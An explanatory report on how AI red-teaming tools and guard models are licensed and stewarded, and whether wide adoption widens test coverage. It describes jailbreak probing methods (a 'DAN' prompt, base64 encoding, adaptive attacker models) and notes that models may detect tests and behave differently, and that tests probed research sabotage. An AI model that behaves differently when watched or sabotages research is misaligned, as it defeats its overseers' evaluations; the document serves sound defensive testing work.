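# Open-source licensing of AI safety and security tools, and whether wide adoption improves coverage across models

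## What are AI safety tools, what does an open licence permit, and what is coverage?

AI safety tools are programs and models that people use to find, measure or block harmful behaviour in AI systems. Most deal with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Some tools test a model by sending it awkward or hostile requests and recording its responses. Others, known as guard models, screen what passes in either direction between a model in use and its users. Companies, universities and governments share many of these tools free, under licences that let anyone copy and change the code.

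When the AI company Anthropic released its testing tool Petri under an open licence in October 2025, it argued that no single organisation could audit every way AI systems might fail, so the wider research community needed good tools. That argument contains three claims: an open licence brings a tool more users, more users test more models, and more users find more kinds of failure. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a scanner might gain thousands of users who all test the same few models.

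### The parts of a test run

A test run has five parts. The evaluation harness is the software that sends test content, such as prompts, scenarios or attacks, to the model under test and records the answers. It then passes the answers to a judge, which may be a simple rule or another model, to determine whether each one counts as a failure. A report collects the results.

These parts are easy to see in garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled the program on Nmap, which discovers the machines on a network by sending packets and reading the replies. Garak sends prompts instead of packets. The test content comes in "probes", each aimed at one kind of weakness, and the judges are called "detectors". A connector links the program to the target, which can be a model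 on the tester's computer, a commercial model on a remote server or a finished application.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chat model will drop its rules in response to a "DAN" ("do anything now") prompt, a type of prompt that circulates online. The tester names the target and the probe in a single command. By default, garak collects five answers to each prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The detector for that probe then searches the answers for phrases such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". If any answer contains one, garak marks the probe as failed and gives the failure rate. It writes a full log of prompts, answers and verdicts, and a shorter "hit log" with only the exchanges in which the target failed.

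Some detectors use methods other than searching for phrases. One checks the software packages a model recommends against the public index of Python packages, since an attacker could register a name the model invented and put malicious code behind it. Garak uses trained classifiers to detect toxic language and misleading claims. Testers can also alter prompts before they reach the target, for instance by paraphrasing them or encoding them in a format such as base64. The collection now holds more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's project page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

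Many of these probes send a fixed list of prompts. Derczynski and colleagues conceded that this makes an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of what someone could type into a model, so they added probes in which a second model attacks the target. They trained this attacker on conversations that had made earlier targets fail, and it adapts each message to the target's last answer.

Anthropic has handed development of Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026). Petri builds the whole test around an attacking model, called the auditor. The tester supplies a "seed instruction", a plain-language paragraph describing a situation to try. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* concerns flattery of a user in a manic episode. The auditor then invents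 the user, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts) and converses with the target for up to 30 turns. It can also invent tools for the target to use and the results they return. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

A judge model then reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, and explains each score by citing particular messages. The dimensions include unprompted sycophancy and whether the target shows signs of detecting that it is being tested. Petri runs on Inspect, a general evaluation harness, so testers see the scores and transcripts in Inspect's viewer.

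The two designs suit different purposes. Two testers who run the same fixed garak probe on the same model have at least asked it the same things. Petri runs from the same seed may go in different directions, which helps testers find unexpected behaviour but makes results harder to compare. Meridian Labs directs researchers who want a repeatable measurement of a single behaviour to a companion tool, Petri Bloom. Petri also costs more to run. Its full default set of more than 170 seeds typically takes a few hours and incurs noticeable model fees.

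Guard models, the other main kind of tool, are mostly used after a model's release. Most commercial deployments now use them on both input and output, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026). An input guard checks the user's request before the main model processes it. An output guard checks the answer and can catch harm that no check of the request would reveal. For example, a harmless question about pesticide toxicity might get an answer that, several paragraphs in, gives a recipe for making the poison.

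Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* can do either job. For a request about how to make a bomb, it returns the word "unsafe" and a code for one of 14 hazard categories, in this case indiscriminate weapons. Other guards have no fixed categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a developer's written policy along with the content, then returns a verdict under that policy and the reasoning behind it. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts on cheating and apply it the same day. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and the reasoning takes time and computing power.

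*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic-language models, notes that the same guard model can moderate live conversations or serve as the judge that scores a target's answers in an evaluation.

### What a licence lets a company do with a scanner

Copyright law generally forbids copying or changing other people's code without permission. A licence gives that permission in advance, on terms the owner chooses. Suppose a company wants to run a scanner like garak on its own models, change it to fit its own systems, sell it inside a product whose code stays secret, and offer it to customers as an online service.

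A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows all four. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), which garak uses, requires a company that passes on the scanner to include a copy of the licence, mark the files it has changed and keep the existing copyright notices. The company may put its own terms on its changes, including terms that keep them closed.

Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights, which a bare permission to copy would leave unsettled. Suppose a firm has patented a way to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and contributes code for that method to an Apache-licensed scanner. By contributing, it grants every user a free licence to the patent, as far as the contributed code needs it, and cannot later charge royalties. A user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the scanner loses the patent licences for it on the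 day of filing. The MIT licence has no patent clause, but the Open Source Initiative argues in *Ensuring Openness Through and In Open Source Licensing* that open source licences have always conveyed patent rights, implicitly where the text does not spell them out.

A copyleft licence lets the company sell the scanner, but not as closed-source software. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone who distributes a modified version must put the whole of it under the GPL and make the source code available. This requirement applies only to distribution, which excludes much of what companies do with software. An organisation that copies a program for its own use is "just making the copies for itself", according to the Free Software Foundation's *Licensing and Compliance Lab*. So the company could modify a GPL scanner and install it on every machine it owns without publishing anything. The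 requirement doesn't apply to a hosted service either, because the customers never receive a copy. GNU (2018), the project behind the GPL, confirms in its FAQ that a company running a modified GPL program on a website need not release its changes.

The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) exists to close this gap, which is a large one for anyone who hoped that copyleft would bring improvements back to the original project. Section 13 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) requires anyone who modifies the program to offer the source of the modified version to everyone who uses that version over a network. This duty does not apply to a company that hosts an unmodified copy. The licence covers a program's output only if the output is itself a covered work, so it does not cover a scanner's results, such as a table of failure rates.

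A source-available licence lets people read the code, and usually run and change it, but bars some commercial uses, typically running a hosted service that competes with the owner's. BSSw's *Is your open-source code being used for good or evil?*, a note on a scientific software site, gives the Server Side Public License, the Elastic License 2.0 and the Business Source License as well-known examples. It adds that people often confuse such licences with open source because the code is public.

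A use-restricted licence forbids listed purposes instead. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, which also governs Llama Guard 4, lets a company use, change and redistribute the models as long as it obeys Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). A licence can belong to more than one family. This one also sets a commercial limit, requiring any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to ask Meta for a separate licence.

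| Licence | Run internally | Change | Sell inside a closed product | Offer as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the notices | Yes |
| Copyleft (GPL) | Yes | Yes | No: buyers must get the source, under the GPL | Yes, without releasing changes |
| Copyleft (AGPL) | Yes | Yes | No: buyers must get the source, under the AGPL | Yes, but users of a modified version must get its source |
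| Source-available | Usually | Usually | Depends on the licence | Usually not, if it competes with the owner |
| Use-restricted | For permitted purposes | For permitted purposes | For permitted purposes, and the limits pass to the buyer | For permitted purposes |

Only permissive and copyleft licences count as open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets ten conditions for the label, and clause 6 rules out any restriction on using a program "in a specific field of endeavor". The clause gives business and genetic research as examples. Its stated purpose was commercial: the drafters wanted companies to join in, and they feared licences that looked open but shut business users out. The same wording excludes bans with a moral aim. On the question of whether an author can keep bad people from using a program, the Open Source Initiative answers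 that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". (It also dislikes the word "permissive", on the ground that it makes copyleft conditions look like restrictions. The word has stuck all the same.)

Practical arguments also support the rule. One author might forbid use in meat production and another use in war, and Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) argues that a program's users could never keep track of all such terms. Meshed Insights' *No To "No Hacking" Clauses* (2017) argues that a vague restriction leaves a company's developers unsure whether they may proceed, so they ask a manager, who asks a lawyer. A scanner like garak consists largely of attacks, so a clause against "harmful use" would raise that doubt for its intended users. These arguments rest on experience rather than measurement, and they do not settle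 whether a restriction might still do more good than harm.

A single test run can involve several licences. The harness is code, the test content may be a collection of texts, and the judge may be a model whose weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves) come from another source. The garak project keeps large text collections and model files out of its code repository, and users can load them from a separate host. An open source licence on the harness does not cover such material. Clause 9 of the Open Source Definition forbids a licence from restricting other software distributed with the program, and texts and data have a separate standard, the Open Definition, which adapts the software wording to "works" in general. A company could therefore run an Apache-licensed harness with Llama Guard 4 as the judge and be bound by Meta's use policy. One model can also come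 with two documents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* places the weights under both Apache 2.0 and the company's own usage policy.

None of these licences gives access to the model being tested. Anyone who tests a commercial model is bound by its provider's terms, and Meridian Labs warns Petri users that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests.

### Coverage as a grid

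Coverage can be shown as a table with one row for each model that matters and one column for each kind of failure. A cell is full once somebody has tested that model for that failure. Model coverage is the share of these models that anyone has tested, and failure coverage is the share of these kinds of failure that the available tests can detect. The share of full cells depends on both.

A grid of 20 models and 12 kinds of failure has 240 cells. If a tool has tests for 6 of those kinds, and its users have run all the tests on 5 of the models, they have filled 5 × 6 = 30 cells, or 12.5% of the grid. Now suppose 15 new users adopt the tool.

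| What the 15 new users do | Cells full | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same tests on the same 5 models | 5 × 6 = 30 | 12.5% |
| Stay with the 5 models but contribute 3 new kinds of test | 5 × 9 = 45 | 18.75% |
| Each test a different one of the other 15 models | 20 × 6 = 120 | 50% |
| Test the other 15 models and contribute 3 new kinds of test, which everyone runs | 20 × 9 = 180 | 75% |

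The tool gains the same number of users in every row of this table, but its final coverage ranges from unchanged to six times the original, so we can't distinguish these cases by counting users or downloads.

A contributed test adds more coverage when the tool already reaches more models. If users have run every available test on every model they have reached, one more model adds as many cells as there are tests, and one more kind of test adds as many cells as there are models. At the start, a new model adds 6 cells and a new kind of test adds 5. Once the tool has reached all 20 models, a new kind of test adds 20. The makers' argument is strongest at this point, because each new test can be run on every model the tool already reaches. But users have to go back and run it on those models. If they run the 3 new kinds on only the original 5 models, the total is 120 + 15 = 135 cells, or 56.25%,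 well short of 180.

Any such percentage depends on how the grid's rows and columns are defined. Derczynski and colleagues noted that companies change their models while the models are in use, sometimes from one day to the next. Each row therefore represents one version of a model, and a full cell can go out of date when the model changes. The columns depend on which list of failures is used. garak can sort the same results under several published lists of AI weaknesses, and its developers warned that different lists give different headline results. Meta divides hazards into 14 categories for Llama Guard 4, while Petri's judge has 38 dimensions, some of which are not failures. Even a full grid would leave out kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

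A full cell may also rest on weak evidence, because any test that someone ran counts, whether or not it was reliable. A test is reliable if a clean result gives good reason to think that the failure is rare. Suppose a scanner sends 100 independent prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 3%, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The run therefore rules out, at the 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about 3%, and only for the kind of prompts it sent. Five answers to the same prompt give a tester less information than answers to five different prompts. The run also rules out less if the judge misses some failures. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English answers on Meta's own test set, and with a judge of that quality, the same clean run would be consistent with failure rates of up to about 4.3%.

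Petri's first run is a fair example of the difference. Anthropic used it to test 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, which touched many cells at once, and called the result "both very provisional and extremely valuable". The company said that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases and that the limits of current AI models as auditors also limited the tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios in January. However, more scenarios do not help if the target can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently from how it does elsewhere. Models can often tell from artificial details in the set-up. Anthropic has tried to remove some of those details with an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

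The 15 users who repeat the same tests on the same 5 models add no cells to the grid, but they can make the 30 existing ones more trustworthy if they use new prompts or a different judge. If they rerun the tests unchanged, they add a little statistical weight but miss whatever the original tests missed.

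## Which licences do AI safety tools carry, and who controls the tools?

Most well-known open tools for testing AI models carry permissive licences. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten, with licences taken from GitHub on 9 November. Five are under Apache 2.0, four are under MIT, and one, a small scanner called promptmap, is under the GPL. The table below covers seven of the ten, along with Petri, two guard models and a dataset, and names each tool's steward, the organisation that maintains it and decides what goes into it.

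| Tool | Purpose | Licence | Steward | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Evaluating and attacking AI applications | MIT | OpenAI | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 |
| garak | Scanning models for weaknesses | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA | 0.18.0, after 9 November 2026 |
| A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) | Attacking agents and scanning the software around them | Apache 2.0 | Tencent | 4.6.9, 5 November 2026 |
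| Giskard | Testing library | Apache 2.0 | Giskard | giskard-agents 1.0.6, 25 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Scripting attacks that run over several messages | MIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 |
| Inspect | General evaluation harness | MIT | UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.288, 7 November 2026 |
| AgentDojo | Testing agents against instructions hidden in what they read | MIT | ETH Zurich | 0.1.35, 27 October 2025 |
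| Petri | Automated audits of model behaviour | Open source | Meridian Labs | 3.0, May 2026 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | Llama 4 licence (use-restricted) | Meta | 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guard model | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | OpenAI | 2025 |
| hh-rlhf | Dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers | Labelled MIT, without the licence text | Anthropic | – |

Promptfoo's code repository, NVIDIA's garak package page and the UK AI Security Institute's package listing, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), confirm the licences of those three tools. Anthropic calls Petri open source, but neither its announcement of the latest version nor Meridian Labs' project page names the licence, so a company that wants to build on Petri has to check the repository.

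The three tools missing from the table are promptmap, DeepTeam and FuzzyAI. DeepTeam and FuzzyAI are licensed under Apache 2.0. According to Agent Security Index, promptmap and FuzzyAI have never had a numbered release on GitHub, and as of early November, promptmap's code had not changed for eleven months. A company may still use such a scanner freely, but its attacks are not being updated as models change.

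Licence terms vary more among guard models and datasets, most of which are hosted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared licences on GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub projects mostly used traditional open source licences. Models on Hugging Face had a wider mix, including licences written for AI, such as OpenRAIL, which restricts how people may use a model. Companies were more likely than individuals to choose a proprietary AI licence, and individuals were more likely to give no licence.

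### Can users rely on a "permissive" label?

The hh-rlhf dataset is labelled MIT on Hugging Face, but its files don't include the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that this is normal on Hugging Face.

Researchers traced supply chains that run from a training dataset to a model and then to an application that loads the model. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those with at least one "like", added the models these were built from, and looked up the training datasets each one listed. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned the models and parsed the code to confirm that it loaded them. This produced 124,278 complete chains. In 28,724 of them, the dataset, the model and the application all had a permissive licence label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause).

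For every item in those 28,724 chains, the team collected the files that usually contain licence terms and ran them through ScanCode, a program that recognises more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. An item passed if it contained at least 90% of the licence text and at least one copyright notice.

| Item | Number audited | Had the licence text | Had a copyright notice | Had both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
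| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample did no better. The team checked 462 of their items, and only seven passed. Even when models had both documents, only 121 of their 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) kept the copyright notice.

Missing documents matter because permissive licences require anyone who passes on the work to include them. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the licence may not cover reuse without these documents, which would leave the work under ordinary copyright. Courts have enforced the conditions of open source licences.

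Someone who only wants to test a model probably faces much less risk than a pass rate of 2.3% suggests. An owner who labels a dataset MIT has publicly offered to share it, and would have a weak complaint against a user who failed to copy a notice that never existed. The licence conditions also apply mainly to passing on copies, so a laboratory that runs the dataset on its own machines faces little risk. A company that ships a guard model inside a product faces more. The risk is greatest when the uploader never owned the files, because the label then grants no rights, even if the full licence text is included.

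Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training data, so the chains the team could trace in the audit may not be typical. The search by file name also missed some licence texts, but in a validation sample it found 93.6% of what a full scan would find, so the missed texts can't explain most of the gap. The team did not study safety tools as a group. Harnesses such as garak and Inspect are on GitHub, where about three quarters of the applications passed. The low figures apply to the places where testers get guard models and test content.

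Wang and colleagues looked instead for licences that contradict each other. In February 2025 they searched for GitHub projects with at least five stars that load models from Hugging Face, then traced each model back to its base models and training data. Of the 12,180 projects, 3,988 models and 708 datasets in the sample, 35.4% declared no licence. The team counted a conflict wherever an item's licence was more permissive than the licence of something it depended on. By this measure, 52% of the supply chains had at least one conflict.

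That figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes MIT-licensed programs that load Apache-licensed models. Developers routinely combine the two, with each part under its own terms. The team reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and by the time of writing developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight. Six of the 11 involved AI-specific licences such as Llama 2's. An MIT-licensed harness that uses Llama Guard 4 as its judge would raise the same kind of conflict.

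Asking the owner about a licence doesn't always help. On GitHub, developers closed 61% of the licence questions in the sample within a day. On Hugging Face, half of the questions about models were still open after two years.

### How garak left the GPL

A tool's licence can also change. In June 2023 garak was under the GPL, and it then moved to Apache 2.0. The project later moved from the personal GitHub account of its founder, Leon Derczynski, to NVIDIA's account. That transfer came after version 0.10.0, since the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI lists that release under Derczynski's account. The copyright line still names Derczynski.

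Neither garak's home page nor its package page gives a reason for the change of licence. The change lets companies sell closed products built on garak, which may have been the maintainers' aim. Derczynski and colleagues write on the project's home page that many companies have built successful products on garak, but this does not show that the new licence led to those products. Anyone who kept a copy from June 2023 can still use it under the GPL.

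Leaving the GPL normally takes the agreement of everyone who owns copyright in the code, which is easiest to get before many outsiders have contributed. The steward of a permissively licensed tool can release later versions under stricter terms without asking contributors, as long as it keeps their notices. The move to Apache 2.0 therefore made garak easier to build on, but also easier to make proprietary. Users of a permissively licensed tool depend more on the steward's intentions than users of a copyleft tool with many copyright owners do.

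### Petri goes to a nonprofit, Promptfoo to OpenAI

The organisation that controls a tool decides which contributions to accept, which models the tool can connect to and which new attacks to add first. These choices matter more when that organisation also sells models the tool tests. In 2026 Anthropic gave up control of Petri, and OpenAI acquired control of Promptfoo.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other organisations use it too, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs so that Petri would stay independent of any AI lab and people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible". Anthropic compared this to donating the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting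 models to outside tools, to the Linux Foundation. The AI Security Institute's red team now works on Petri with Meridian Labs.

Anthropic no longer makes decisions about Petri's code after the handover, but that does not make every Petri result neutral. In the example commands published by Meridian Labs, Claude models act as both auditor and judge, and the target is an OpenAI model. Testers can choose other models for any role, but those who copy the example will be using an Anthropic model to grade a competitor's. Anthropic's announcement gives no details of who will pay for Petri's development.

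Promptfoo began in 2024 as a tool for developers to test their own AI applications. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool by then. They promised to maintain the open-source version and to keep supporting models from many providers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported that OpenAI pledged to keep the current licence.

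OpenAI has so far kept Promptfoo's command-line program and library under the MIT licence, along with ModelAudit, a separate Promptfoo scanner that looks for security problems in model files. Promptfoo's documentation still gives an Anthropic model as an example of a grader. OpenAI has also come to rely on Promptfoo. In June it announced that it was winding down its own Evals product, and OpenAI (2026) recommended that users move to Promptfoo.

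Promptfoo's program is under the MIT licence, but by default its red-teaming runs rely on Promptfoo's servers to write the attacks and grade the answers. The free edition allows 10,000 "probes" a month. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* defines a probe as a single request to the system under test, whereas in garak it is a whole set of prompts aimed at one weakness. Ordinary evaluations don't count towards the limit, nor do the calls that write attacks or grade answers.

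Suppose a tester sends 100 single-message attacks for each of 12 kinds of failure. That takes 1,200 probes per model, so a month's allowance covers eight models. If each attack is a conversation in which the tester sends ten messages, one model takes 12,000 probes, which is more than the monthly allowance. A small company checking its own chatbot may never reach the limit, but a research group comparing many models soon would.

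Promptfoo says it limits use because some tests need computing power to write attacks and grade answers. However, according to its *Configuring Inference*, the limit still applies when testers use their own account with a model provider or run the models on their own machines. These testers pay for or supply most of the computing power themselves, so the limit also serves to steer heavy users towards the paid edition.

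Some tests run only on Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists these as the tests for harmful content and bias, those for medical and financial applications, several security tests and many of the stronger jailbreak methods. In a default run, the servers receive a description of the application, the prompts and the target's answers. If a competitor of OpenAI tested an unreleased model with the default settings, it would send its transcripts to Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns. The competitor could avoid this by generating and grading everything itself, but it would lose the server-only tests unless it bought the edition that runs entirely on its own equipment.

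### What a licence secures when a steward fails

If OpenAI lost interest in Promptfoo or began choosing tests that favour its own models, anyone could fork the last MIT-licensed version. Users could keep running the copies they had, and outsiders could compare versions to see whether any tests had been removed. Customers of closed products have no such fallback, and those products are often sold. Agent Security Index compared six commercial platforms, and three of them have found buyers since November 2025, though one of the sales has not yet closed.

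A fork of Promptfoo would start without the tests that run only on the company's servers. It would also need a new name and new maintainers, and would have to persuade users to switch, because they would keep getting updates from the original project. Open code also gives only partial protection against bias, because anyone can see that a steward has deleted a test but not that the steward decided against writing one.

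Inspect doesn't face the same commercial conflict because its steward, a government institute, sells no models. JJ Allaire, now a founder at Meridian Labs, led Inspect's development as a staff engineer at the institute. In *Case study* (2024), he described its main purpose as providing technical infrastructure for collaboration on safety testing. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The version number rose by 17 in the six weeks to 7 November 2026.

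Other evaluators now depend on that work. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect, and Petri also runs on it. If the institute stopped maintaining Inspect, the MIT licence would let any of these groups take over the code, though somebody would still have to pay for the work. Meridian Labs would be well placed to take over because Inspect's creator is one of its founders.

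Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, has already run short of money. The nonprofit Arcadia Impact manages it under contract to the institute. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked for enough money to double its team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but the team shrank to 1.2 because the institute's budget was tight and a tax change took part of the contract money. Arcadia Impact estimated in its funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, that it had at most two thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most contributors within three days.

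Government testers in Britain and the United States had already reported that some tests in the collection crashed and others failed silently, for instance because of a badly configured tool. Users therefore did their own checks before trusting a result, and often repeated each other's work. Arcadia Impact warned that without more money it might have to stop most reviews and bug fixes. Donors provided the $50,000 it asked for, though two wrote that a larger funder should support the project in the long run. The collection has since grown from about 90 tests to more than 200, and each can break when the software it depends on changes.

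## Does a permissive licence bring a safety tool more users?

Maintaining a free tool costs money, as the shortage at Inspect Evals showed, and a permissive licence removes most of a steward's power to charge for the code. Stewards accept this partly because they expect a tool that anyone can take, change and sell to attract more users. They give five reasons: the tool is free, companies' lawyers have little to check, firms can build it into products they sell, outsiders can inspect the code, and other testers can reproduce the results. Organisations emphasise different reasons and disagree about how much the price matters.

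### The argument and the people who make it

The British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) announced in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) that its Inspect harness was "freely available for the AI community to use". It expected users to range from start-ups and universities to other governments. Derczynski and colleagues write on garak's home page that the scanner is open source because it "aims to lift the LLM security poverty line". In computer security, organisations below the "poverty line" cannot afford to protect themselves properly.

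A free scanner still costs money to use. Lindberg (2025) writes in *HTTPS for AI* that a company using garak has to hire security specialists and build its own set-up around the tool. Lindberg was writing for Open Core Ventures, an investment firm that had a reason to stress the difficulty because it backs a company, also called Garak, that sells a hosted service based on the scanner. Even so, a small business would gain little from a free tool that none of its staff can run.

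In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, argues that open source became a foundation of the modern economy "not by being zero-cost, but by being observable". On this view, people rely on open software more because they can inspect, repair and adapt it than because it is free.

The foundation published this when it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and other technology companies launched on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for securing AI. Tom's Hardware counted over 30 members at the launch and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* now lists more than 100 members, and Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the alliance has moved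 to the Linux Foundation. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, gives another reason to adopt open tools in particular. It argues that a portable defence keeps working when an organisation changes its model or supplier.

NVIDIA cites a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to argue for AI tools that users can inspect and control. Closed AI tools blocked the forensic work because they could not tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions, and it contained the intrusion. This is a good reason to want tools that defenders can run without a supplier's consent. However, the case involved a model rather than a testing tool, and a copyleft licence would give defenders the same freedom as a permissive one.

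François, Péran and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for openness in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. The paper reports on the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers and practitioners. They argue that openness lets outsiders scrutinise safety tools and lets communities adapt safeguards to their own languages and cultures. Developers who control their own tools are also less exposed when a supplier changes a model unexpectedly. These arguments support openness in general and don't favour permissive licences over copyleft ones.

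François and colleagues also describe what makes safe deployment hard for developers who build on open models. Tools duplicate one another and often don't work together, new risks appear faster than developers can update their safeguards, and regulations add technical requirements. A different licence would solve none of these problems. In child safety, though, the need for permission is a serious obstacle. Companies need Microsoft's approval to use PhotoDNA, which recognises known abuse images, and the nonprofit Thorn must approve access to one of the few dedicated datasets. Opening such tools might well bring them more users, but laws on possessing abuse material would still limit what anyone could share.

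The UK AI Safety Institute hoped that Inspect would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), on a European Commission website, also presented Inspect as an answer to the problem of standardised testing. If a developer publishes a score obtained with Inspect, anyone can install the same version, read how it calculates the score and run the test again. To reproduce the result, they also need the same test content, judge and model version, and Inspect's licence doesn't guarantee access to any of these.

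The argument that permissive licences reduce legal work is older than AI tools. *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) reports that supporters of the BSD licence, an early permissive licence, believed the GPL discouraged commercial users. Meshed Insights raised a similar objection to vague bans on misuse. The reduction in legal work depends on the licence paperwork being in order, which Jewitt and colleagues found to be rare for permissively labelled datasets and models on Hugging Face.

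The Linux Foundation points out that anyone can sell new products built on open source, as the company Garak does. Its main product is a hosted service, which it could have kept closed even under the GPL. But Lindberg reports that the company can also install its software alongside models on a customer's own infrastructure. The permissive licence lets it keep that version closed, whereas the GPL would not.

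| Step in the argument | Who makes it | Would a copyleft licence do as well? |
|---|---|---|
| No price | UK AI Safety Institute, Derczynski and colleagues | Yes |
| Little legal review | Supporters of the BSD licence | Nearly, for use inside a company; no, for products |
| Freedom to build commercial products | Linux Foundation | Yes for a hosted service under the GPL; no for closed software that customers install |
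| Code that outsiders can inspect | Linux Foundation, NVIDIA, François and colleagues | Yes |
| Results that others can reproduce | UK AI Safety Institute | Yes |

Most of the argument therefore supports any open-source licence, permissive or not. A permissive licence should matter most to firms that ship a tool to customers inside closed software. The GPL places no obligations on a university, a government institute or an AI company that only runs the tool on its own machines, so a permissive licence should make little difference to them.

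### Licences and use in older software

Researchers have compared permissive and copyleft software since the early 2000s, mostly using public records of general-purpose projects. In *Impacts of License Choice and Organizational Sponsorship on User Interest and Development*, Stewart, Ammeter and Maruping (2006) studied 138 utilities, software development tools and games. They took their data from Freshmeat, a website that listed open-source software, and from the projects' home pages. They measured user interest by the number of people who subscribed to a project.

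Projects with less restrictive licences gained more user interest over time, as did projects sponsored by an organisation, especially one outside the market, such as a nonprofit. Projects with both a non-market sponsor and an unrestrictive licence attracted the most interest. An earlier conference paper by Stewart, Ammeter and Maruping (2005) suggested that this was because a sponsor eases users' worries about cost and quality, while a restrictive licence may make software seem less useful.

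If people value a permissive licence because it lets them do more with the software, it should matter most for projects with many possible uses. Stewart and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference, which fits poorly with the argument that permissive licences increase adoption. However, they counted a project's subscribers, who have shown interest in it but may never have run the program.

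Among AI tools, Inspect comes closest to the favoured combination of licence and steward, while garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo have companies as stewards. If the old pattern held for these tools, both the steward and the licence would affect their popularity.

In *The Effects of Open Source License Choice on Software Reuse*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Brewer (2012) used a measure closer to actual use. For each of 9,570 packages in the software repository of Fedora 16, a version of the Linux operating system, he counted how many other packages needed it to run. He compared packages with permissive licences (MIT, BSD or Apache) to packages with restrictive ones, either the GPL or the Lesser GPL (LGPL), a milder copyleft licence that lets closed programs link to a library.

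| Category | Packages: copyleft / permissive | Median reuse | Mean reuse | Share never reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All packages | 7,263 / 2,307 | 0 / 1 | 4.4 / 9.7 | 56% / 44% |
| System components | 1,740 / 662 | 2 / 4 | 10.7 / 21.1 | 33% / 19% |
| User interface | 285 / 124 | 0 / 1 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 69% / 44% |
| Development tools | 2,356 / 1,084 | 0 / 0 | 3.7 / 6.1 | 58% / 50% |
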